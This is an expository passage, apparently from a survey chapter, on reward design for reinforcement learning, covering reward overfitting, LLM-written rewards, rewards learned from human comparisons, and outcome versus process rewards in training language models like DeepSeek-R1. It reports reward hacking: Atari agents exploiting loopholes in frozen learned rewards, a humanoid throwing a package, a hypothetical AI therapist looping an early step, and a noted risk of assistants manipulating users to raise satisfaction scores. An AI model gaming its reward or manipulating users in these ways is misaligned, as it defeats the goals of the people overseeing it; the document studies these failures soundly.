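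They trained this network over many lifetimes. Each lifetime began with a new agent whose policy was random. The agent learned from the network's rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the task's own reward it collected over its lifetime. They then worked out how the network's rewards had changed the agent's policy, and used this to adjust the network in the direction that would have raised the total. Only the network carried over to the next lifetime.

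In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it. In another task, two objects swapped their values every 250 attempts. Shortly before each swap, the network began to penalize going to the object that was still better, which made the agent less committed to that object and quicker to adapt to the swap.

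Zheng and colleagues describe the knowledge in a reward as "what" an agent should strive to do, and the knowledge in a policy as "how" it should behave. A reward takes longer than a policy to affect behaviour because it works only through learning, but it may still be useful when the agent changes. The researchers tested this by swapping the agent's controls, so that left became right and up became down. New agents could still learn from the reward network, while policies trained on the old controls did badly. The network also helped agents with extra diagonal moves. It helped agents that learned by Q-learning too, although the researchers had trained it only with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together.

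That last result limits the claim that the best reward depends on the learner. The best reward for one algorithm may still be a good one for another, particularly if both start with no knowledge of the same task. But the "what" in that result includes means as well as ends. The network rewarded visiting new places, which is a means of finding the goal. The reward carried over to new controls because it depended on how the agent's state changed, regardless of which action caused the change.

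### Trial and error in practice

Designers rarely search for a reward this systematically. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They try a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust. Because they judge each reward by how well a particular agent learns from it, they may end up with one that works only for that agent. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

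To measure it, they returned to the hungry-thirsty world. They chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward function for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, and counted the steps on which the agents weren't hungry. They then changed one setting of the algorithm and repeated the procedure.

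They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07. Ignoring ties, a reward function that beat another at the first setting had only about a 54% chance of beating it at the second. The other changes of γ gave 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the estimates, gave 0.11.

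The results for γ are harder to interpret because γ also helps determine which policy is optimal. A change in the ranking could therefore reflect a change in the problem as well as in the learner. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, and the correlation was still weak. The count also covers all of training, so it favours rewards that agents learn from quickly, even if a slower one eventually leads to an equally good policy.

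To compare algorithms, Booth and her co-authors used 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand, all of which made the right policy optimal at least when food and water were close together. They trained agents with Q-learning and with three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. The rankings for PPO and A2C had a τ of 0.25, and those for PPO and Q-learning had a τ of 0.13. For the other four pairs, τ was between −0.08 and −0.01. PPO and A2C had the same best reward function, which was the designer's own measure, but the best reward function differed in the other five comparisons.

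The table shows some of the reward functions from these experiments.

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own measure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best in the search by Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Much better with γ = 0.8 than with 0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Much better with DDQN than with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
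| An expert's reward that favours staying at the water | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

With the reward in the third row, the learner spent about 94,300 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 and about 12,600 at γ = 0.99. With the reward in the fourth row, the first test gave 232,055 steps for DDQN and 107 for A2C. Booth and her co-authors picked that reward because the difference was so large, and selecting a result this way tends to exaggerate the effect. When they ran the test 30 more times, the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000, so much of the gap remained.

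They also watched 30 people design a reward for this world in a one-hour session. The participants could also choose the algorithm and its settings, and could win a bonus for a good agent. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, though most were students. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the designer's own measure, but 97% of participants added rewards for something else.

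Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted it: with at least one standard algorithm, a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than the one they submitted. One participant rejected a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that gave about 1,000. The test didn't account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so a submitted reward may have worked well with those. Overfitting is a problem mainly if someone reuses the reward with another algorithm or to compare algorithms. A new method could then look worse only because someone had tuned the reward to the old one.

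Of the participants, 53% also submitted a reward that made the wrong policy optimal in some layouts, usually when food and water were far apart. Most of them had rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards. For example, the participant who submitted the reward in the last row of the table reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent can collect that reward at every step by drinking forever. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

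Booth and her co-authors recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first version stays the same when the algorithm changes and is the one to use for comparing agents. Deriving the second version from the first by potential-based shaping would keep the optimal policy the same.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop that most such systems share and introduces a benchmark, BIRD, for comparing them. A language model reads a description of the task, and usually the code of the simulated environment, and proposes several reward functions as short programs. The system checks that the programs run, trains a policy with each and evaluates the policies. It keeps the best reward function, and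 the model revises it using what happened in training. The system repeats this several times, and one search in the benchmark's standard setup trains 40 policies.

In one round of a system called Eureka, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors. After training, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did.

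Automated reward search can help a lot when the learner is fixed. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of reward on 12 robot-arm tasks, using the same learning algorithm throughout. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, but it led to a success rate of 17%. The success rate was 74% with rewards written by people, 87% with rewards from Eureka, and 90% with rewards from RDA, the paper's own system.

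In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build rewards from a pool of reusable components, weighted partly by how closely each component's reward tracked the agent's performance during training. Weights fitted to one learning algorithm's training runs may not suit another algorithm. They write that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned", but their definition of the reward design problem lists the learning algorithm separately from the reward.

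The BIRD experiments use the same learning algorithm throughout each set of tasks. For the robot arm and some simple simulated bodies, the researchers chose a modest algorithm because a stronger one solves several of the arm tasks with almost any reasonable reward. This fits the conjecture by Sorg and his co-authors that special rewards matter less as agents become less limited.

The researchers also measured how far the generated rewards were from the reference reward supplied with each environment. This distance is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the arm tasks, the average distance was 0.2 to 0.3 and rose slightly over five rounds. It fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in 10. Rewards closer to the reference did not generally produce better policies. The search found rewards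 that this learner could use, without moving closer to the reference reward.

How the system evaluates the policies also matters. Lee and his co-authors instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka, which evaluated policies by numbers such as the success rate, found a reward that led the humanoid to throw the package to the target. A throw reaches the same final state as a push, so the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

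RDA instead splits the instruction into smaller steps and has a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, check each step on video. In one round, it noticed that the humanoid was leaning on the box with its torso. The system then changed the reward program so that moving the box forward counted only to the extent that both hands were touching it:

reward for pushing = forward motion × the smaller of the two hands' contact scores

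This writes the means directly into the reward. The humanoid was already delivering the package reliably after the first rounds, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this score and Eureka 0.47, but Eureka succeeded slightly more often. The scores came from another vision-language model, so they may share some of the errors of the model that guided the search.

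The BIRD researchers looked for such blind spots in a small study. Two of them rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They separately rated whether the agent completed the task and how naturally it did so, meaning how closely its behavior matched what they expected. On the clips that both had rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. These figures rest on only 24 and 17 clips, and both raters knew the purpose of the study.

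The clearest result came from a humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but raters judged all 9 unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers also wrote movements by hand. A humanoid that hopped while facing backwards, or rocked in place, earned a comparable reward, which suggests that the reference reward itself was at fault. But nearly all the humanoid clips got the lowest rating for naturalness, including those with low rewards. The study therefore shows that a high reward was no sign of natural movement, but not that a higher reward made the movements worse. Across all tasks, 15% of the clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness.

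In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the environment's separate reward for patient preferences.

A person watching the video would have trouble seeing that force. On the assistive tasks, the raters' judgements of completion correlated with the benchmark's score at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 on the simpler arm tasks. The vision-language model was least accurate on the policies that scored highest, where its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that relies on such a model therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. The researchers recommend giving the model measurements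 that the video doesn't show clearly, such as the humanoid's speed. For the scratching arm, the obvious measurement to add would be the contact force.

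## How human judgements mix means with ends

A designer who doesn't want to write a reward function by hand can ask other people what they want. These people can state a goal, fill in a table of scores, or compare examples of behaviour so that a program can infer the reward. In each case, they tend to express preferences about means as well as ends.

### Stating a goal or a reward

Rani and colleagues recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half specified objectives, and the other half predicted what would happen under objectives they were given. Everyone did three simulated tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a battery-powered self-driving car picking up a passenger.

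In the specification task, participants watched a video of the desired behaviour and then specified it as both a goal and a reward function. For the goal, they listed the facts that should hold at the end. For the reward function, they filled in a table with a score for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers compared the goals with the correct list of facts and computed the optimal behaviour for each table.

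In the main study, 17.8% of the goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the reward functions. The most common mistake was to list facts that had been true only along the way. For example, a participant might include "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. No robot can satisfy a goal that requires it both to be holding the suitcase and to have put it down. A reward function can give points for holding the suitcase and still lead to the right behaviour, which may be why the participants did better with rewards.

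The researchers then ran two follow-ups. In the first, five new participants saw videos that also highlighted when a fact stopped being true. In the second, fifteen people did only the suitcase task and scored facts but not actions.

| Study | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos that highlighted facts becoming false | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
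| Scores for facts only | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The jump in the second row suggests that many participants in the main study had not noticed which facts were no longer true. The mistake is therefore partly due to inattention, and better videos removed much of it.

Participants still preferred goals. In the main study, 13 of 15 found them easier to specify, and specifying a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward function. Participants who had to predict behaviour picked the right video out of three about equally often with goals (93.3%) and rewards (91.1%), and most also found goals easier.

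The samples are small, and in the first follow-up, goals and rewards differ by only one specification. The tasks had only six or seven facts each, nothing happened by chance, and the robots couldn't get stuck in loops. The lack of loops probably makes reward functions look better than they otherwise would, because rewarding a means does most harm when an agent can collect the reward repeatedly, as the simulated cyclist did by riding in circles.

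### Learning a reward from comparisons

Judging behaviour is often easier than specifying it. In reward learning from comparisons, a person watches two short clips of an agent and says which is better. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent then trains on the learned reward.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used this method for video games, with clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. They assumed that a person chooses the first clip with probability

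P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two clips. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first is higher by 1 it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3 it is 95%. The program adjusts a neural network until the rewards it produces make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that people consider only the rewards inside the clips, but they also think about what will probably happen next. Suppose one clip ends with the parcel robot just in front of the door and the other with it in the far corner. Neither clip shows a delivery, so if only deliveries bring reward, both sums are 0 and the formula predicts an even split. But nearly everyone would choose the first clip. The network can fit this choice only by giving a higher reward to the squares near the door. Those squares have a high value because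 they lead to a delivery, and the program has recorded that value as reward.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from human comparisons can end up measuring value instead of reward. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, the reward for that state is the same in both clips, so the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The standard formula treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward of every state is its value plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

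### How much confusion is too much

Mixing a little value into the reward could be harmless, or even useful for rewarding progress. The three-state example by Marklund and colleagues, with its stepping stone between a common state and a goal, shows when it is harmful. As before, the rewards of these states are −1, 0 and 20 respectively. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step.

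An agent that always moves on spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at the stepping stone and the same fraction at the goal. Its average reward per step is therefore

(20 − 1) × ε/(1 + 2ε)

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1. Moving on then appears to earn 21ε/(1 + 2ε) per step, and staying at the stepping stone appears to earn 1.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1/15 |
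|---|---|---|
| Average wait in the common state | 100 steps | 15 steps |
| Learned reward per step for moving on | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Learned reward per step for staying | 1 | 1 |
| True reward per step for moving on | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| True reward per step for staying | −1 | −1 |
| Learned reward for the stepping stone above which staying is optimal | 0.20 | 1.25 |

The error makes the agent stay at the stepping stone forever when the wait is long, but does no harm when the wait is short, because the agent can then return to the goal often enough to make moving on worthwhile.

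A larger error causes problems even with the short wait. If the program learns the value function itself, the learned rewards at ε = 1/15 are about 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the stepping stone and 18.9 for the goal. Staying appears to earn 16.8 per step and moving on only 2.1. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, a reward learned from single-step comparisons makes staying optimal whenever the goal's true reward exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 at ε = 1/15. Since the stepping stone's true reward is −1, a goal with a reward below 1 would not be worth visiting, so the learned reward makes the agent stay in almost every case where it should move on.

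Their other main theorem concerns partial confusion. They define its degree, β, by

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

ignoring differences of scale and added constants. However small β is, staying becomes optimal if the goal's reward is large enough and ε is small enough. A goal reward of 20 doesn't need much confusion: a β of about 6% is enough at ε = 0.01, and about 13% at ε = 1/15. Giving the stepping stone a reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 10% in the first case and 11% in the second, so it crosses the threshold only in the first.

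These theorems cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in environments with two properties:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The parcel robot's room has both if a delivery ends the task, since the robot can deliver only once but can stand in front of the door for any length of time. Marklund and his co-authors also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of therapy sessions. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a good early step, so transcripts that show it would do well in comparisons. Because a cured patient no longer needs the therapist and brings no further reward, the best policy under the learned reward might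 be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The provider could notice and correct this fault, but the therapist might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

### Evidence from Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. In most runs, a program replaced the human judge and compared clips by the game's score. In others, the judges were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. If they had followed this instruction, the problem of anticipated rewards would hardly have arisen.

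The agents trained on human choices did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Breakout and Pong, the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes do better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the judges marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference produced "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

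Ordinary mistakes were partly to blame. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, which did serious damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In one game, *Beamrider*, human choices worked better than the program's, probably because the contractors' rewards for progress happened to help.

Marklund and colleagues point to another agent from this research, which climbed to the top rung of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* and stayed there instead of going on to fetch a key. They explain this as value recorded as reward. That fits the behaviour, but the agent may instead have been exploiting errors in the learned reward. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in three games, including this one, that raised the learned reward while the game score collapsed. The frozen functions seem to have been learned from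 the program that judged by score, which doesn't anticipate what will happen next. The learned rewards were also imprecise about when the agent scored, and an agent can exploit that without any human confusion about means and ends.

Loopholes persisted only when the reward function was frozen. If people kept comparing new clips during training, they could rate an exploit lower once it became common. This works when the exploit looks bad, as it often does. But a 1.7-second clip of a character standing on the top rung of a ladder looks promising, because it doesn't show how long the character has been there.

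### Rewards as messages

People may also give rewards for means because they expect the learner to understand what the rewards are for. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this with virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Participants had to teach the dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. After each step, they gave feedback on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

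A dog can take this feedback in two ways. If it wants treats, it will look for the behaviour that brings the most of them. If it takes the feedback as a message, it will try to work out which behaviour the owner has in mind, using each treat as evidence that the last step was correct. Rewarding every correct step sends a clear message, but it also lets a dog that wants treats keep earning them by walking back and forth along the path without ever entering the house.

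Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one such profitable loop. Loops that also brought punishments counted only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find them worthwhile. One six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned 1.20 on average, on a scale where treats count as 1 and a shock as −1. A second version of the experiment gave similar results whether the scale consisted only of physical rewards and punishments or only of praise and scolding.

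The participants taught the dog in two main ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction, perhaps because they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. The rest fell into smaller groups.

In this experiment every step came from a different dog, so no participant saw a dog exploit a loop. In later experiments, participants trained a single dog over time, and some of these dogs were learning algorithms that maximized the feedback. The participants still strongly tended to use rewards as messages. A learner that treated their feedback as evidence about the desired behaviour could have learned the task from it, but the feedback misleads a reinforcement learning agent because such an agent adds the rewards up.

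### Judging progress or position

Whether a reward learned from comparisons leads to loops depends on what people give credit for. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider people who judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. They measure this by the advantage of each action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally. An optimal action has an advantage of 0, and any other action has a negative one.

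Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until delivery, with no discounting, so the value of a square is minus the number of steps left. In clip A, the robot walks from 5 steps away to 3 steps away. In clip B, it starts 1 step from the door, steps back and returns. The three models of human choice make three different predictions for this pair of clips.

| What people add up | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
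|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards in the clip | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| The rewards plus the value of the final square | −5 | −3 | 12% |
| The advantages of the actions | 0 | −2 | 88% |

People who judge by the second rule prefer the robot that makes no progress in front of the door, because they give credit for position, whereas people who judge by advantages give credit for progress. In a world without chance events, the two totals differ only by the value of the starting square.

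If people judge by advantages, a program that applies the standard formula will learn the advantage function and treat it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies exactly. The best reward available in any state is 0, so no policy can have a return above 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking optimal actions. This holds for any γ. The result is the same as potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, moving on from the stepping stone would give a reward of 0 and staying would give about −1.19 per step, so staying would lower the agent's return.

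The proof requires the advantages to be exact, but comparisons don't determine them fully. If two clips are equally long, adding 0.5 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. The learned reward for the best action in a state may therefore be above or below 0. If this makes the total around some loop positive, an undiscounted agent will circle forever. If the total around every loop is negative, the agent will end the task as soon as ending gives a higher total reward than continuing, even if the right policy is to carry on.

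Knox and his co-authors tested this on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, a choice that adding a constant doesn't change. Both did equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the most profitable loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is 0, brought the learned rewards for the best actions closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem. Because the simulated judges followed the advantage model by design, these results don't show how closely people follow it. Knox and his co-authors cite their own earlier work as evidence that the model describes human choices better than the standard formula.

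The dog trainers' behaviour suggests that people vary in how they give feedback. Those who rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones were giving something like advantages with a constant added, since they gave a treat for a correct step, whose exact advantage would be 0. That constant let the dog gain reward by going in loops. Those who rewarded any step onto the path were rewarding the dog for where it was.

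What a reward function learns also depends on its inputs. An advantage depends on the action, so a reward function that receives only the state cannot represent it. Such a function, trained on comparisons of single steps from the same state, would learn values even if people judged by progress. The networks in the Atari experiments received the last four frames of the game, which contain some information about movement, but they did not receive the agent's action.

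### Separating goals from beliefs

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) keep the assumption that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip and the value of its final state. They fit a reward function r and a value function V to people's choices at the same time. V accounts for what people expect to happen after the clip, so that r can represent only what they want.

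The two can be separated because r applies to every step and V only to the last state. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out. Suppose the robot ends up in front of the door in both clips, but crosses a rug in one and goes around it in the other. A preference for the second clip shows that the person minds the robot crossing the rug, because the value of standing near the door is the same in both.

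Fitting r and V separately also allows for people who are wrong about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right might prefer a clip in which it moves to the left edge. If the program has a correct model of the grid, and assumes that the person shares this model and judges by advantages, it will infer a large reward at the left edge. If it fits r and V separately, it can attribute the preference to a mistake in V.

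The main theorem has two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first, and that where a clip ends has no lasting effect on this imagined future. Under these assumptions, at least one pair of functions r and V fits the person's choices between clips, and in any pair that fits, r expresses the person's goals. This holds even if the person's beliefs are incorrect.

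In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid, but one of them believed the robot could pass through walls to the other side. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for an entire Atari game. The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out all pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Comparing only clips with the same ending made learning faster, particularly when the values were large compared with the rewards.

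The method also works if people consider only the rewards in the clips, because the program can then set V to zero. It works too if they judge by advantages and understand the environment, but if they are mistaken about it, none of the three methods reliably recovers their goals.

### Acting on one score at a time

The same learned values can be harmful or harmless depending on how an agent uses them. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the learned values are about 18.6 for the stepping stone and 19.8 for the goal. An agent that maximizes its total or average reward stays at the stepping stone. An agent that looks only at the value of the next state moves on to the goal, because 19.8 is higher.

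Knox and colleagues point out that developers of early chatbots, including ChatGPT, used learned scores in the second way. The developers fitted a scoring function to people's comparisons of replies, then trained the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. They treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to 0 across the conversation. This would be an odd choice if the scores were rewards, because a reply can affect everything that follows, but it is correct if they are advantages, because the reply with the highest advantage is also the best for the conversation as a whole.

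It also means that the chatbot gains nothing by prolonging a stage of the conversation that scores well. If a developer instead trained it to maximize the sum of the same scores over a whole conversation, it could have the same reason as the imagined therapist to keep repeating an early step.

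## Scoring results and scoring steps in language model training

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy.

The model typically makes several attempts at the same problem. A program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running tests on the code the model wrote. Training then makes every token of a successful attempt more likely and every token of a failed one less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this score an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward is a sum of scores for the intermediate steps.

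An outcome reward is like a goal in that it leaves the method open, but it reinforces whatever method the model used. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a small model. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. An outcome reward reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones. Much of this error averages out over many attempts, as long as wrong steps lead to wrong answers more often than right steps do. But training on outcomes discourages a bad step only if the step lowers the chance of a correct answer.

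### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from results

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely on results. The researchers skipped the usual first stage, training the model to imitate solutions written by people, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it two equally weighted rewards, neither of which depended on what its reasoning said. The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

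The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

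On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and the number of words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold, though longer answers contain more of most words. The model had learned to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either. This supports Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the end and leave the means to the learner.

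The text the model had already learned to predict contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it probably included examples of this kind of reasoning. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000 of training. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and accuracy then jumped.

Guo and colleagues avoided using learned reward models to score either results or steps in reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit the errors in such scores during long training. They did use a learned score for helpfulness on general requests. In one experiment, performance on programming contests fell as that score rose. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, they therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

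### Paying for one language

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward did not discourage this, since a correct answer earned the same reward whatever mixture of languages the reasoning used. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder problems, while their final answers mostly stay in the language of the question.

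For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then added a reward for consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language was added directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1, it adds as much reward as switching from reasoning with no words in the target language to reasoning written entirely in it.

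To test whether the language reward hurt performance, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without it. The model's language consistency declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model scored about the same on a mathematics test and slightly worse on a coding test. They accepted the lower coding score because people prefer reasoning they can read.

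The readable examples seem to have lowered performance more at first. A version of R1 trained only to imitate them scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. The researchers attribute this gap to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

Mixing languages may also help the model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, followed a small model through training on checkable results. The model mixed languages increasingly often, and its mixed answers were correct more often than its single-language answers to the same questions, so GRPO reinforced the mixing. Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, switched languages on 77.4% of problems posed in Chinese. When they blocked it from producing any English words, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage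 points on 500 mathematics problems but rose on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination.

Blocking words in a finished model probably overstates how much a language reward reduces accuracy, because a model trained with such a reward can adapt to it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a case in which an accuracy-only reward reduced a small model's language consistency to zero and a language reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. How much R1-Zero mixes languages also depends on how it is tested. Li and colleagues found that it did so on 10.9% of problems posed in Chinese, compared with 27.1% for R1, which had been trained to avoid mixing. They suggest that the discrepancy may be due to their method of generating answers, which always picks the most probable next token.

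### Right answers for wrong reasons

Wrong reasoning behind a right answer is harder to notice than mixed languages. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school mathematics. In one problem, a model had to work out how many face masks somebody uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

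In the most outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the correct final answer, and repeated this several times. In the simplest process-based method, it imitated complete solutions written by people. The researchers counted wrong final answers and asked people to check the steps behind the correct ones.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
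|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then own solutions with correct answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods did about equally well on final answers, but the outcome-based one produced many more correct answers with faulty steps. These step figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters see it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

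The methods in the last two rows had a further advantage, because a reward model also chose the best of 96 solutions at test time, while the other methods used a majority vote. Still, a reward model trained only on final answers did surprisingly well on steps, matching one trained on 9,856 human judgements of steps. The model trained on final answers predicted after each step whether the final answer would be correct, so it was estimating a value function. Its predictions agreed with the human judgements of steps 85% of the time, but with the actual correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer.

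They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, but an assistant may raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. They advise using outcome rewards where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process rewards elsewhere. In their own process-based training, they treated each step as a separate task and chose the best of 96 candidates for the next step, so the model could not gain by repeating steps that scored well.

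### Step scores and rubrics since 2025

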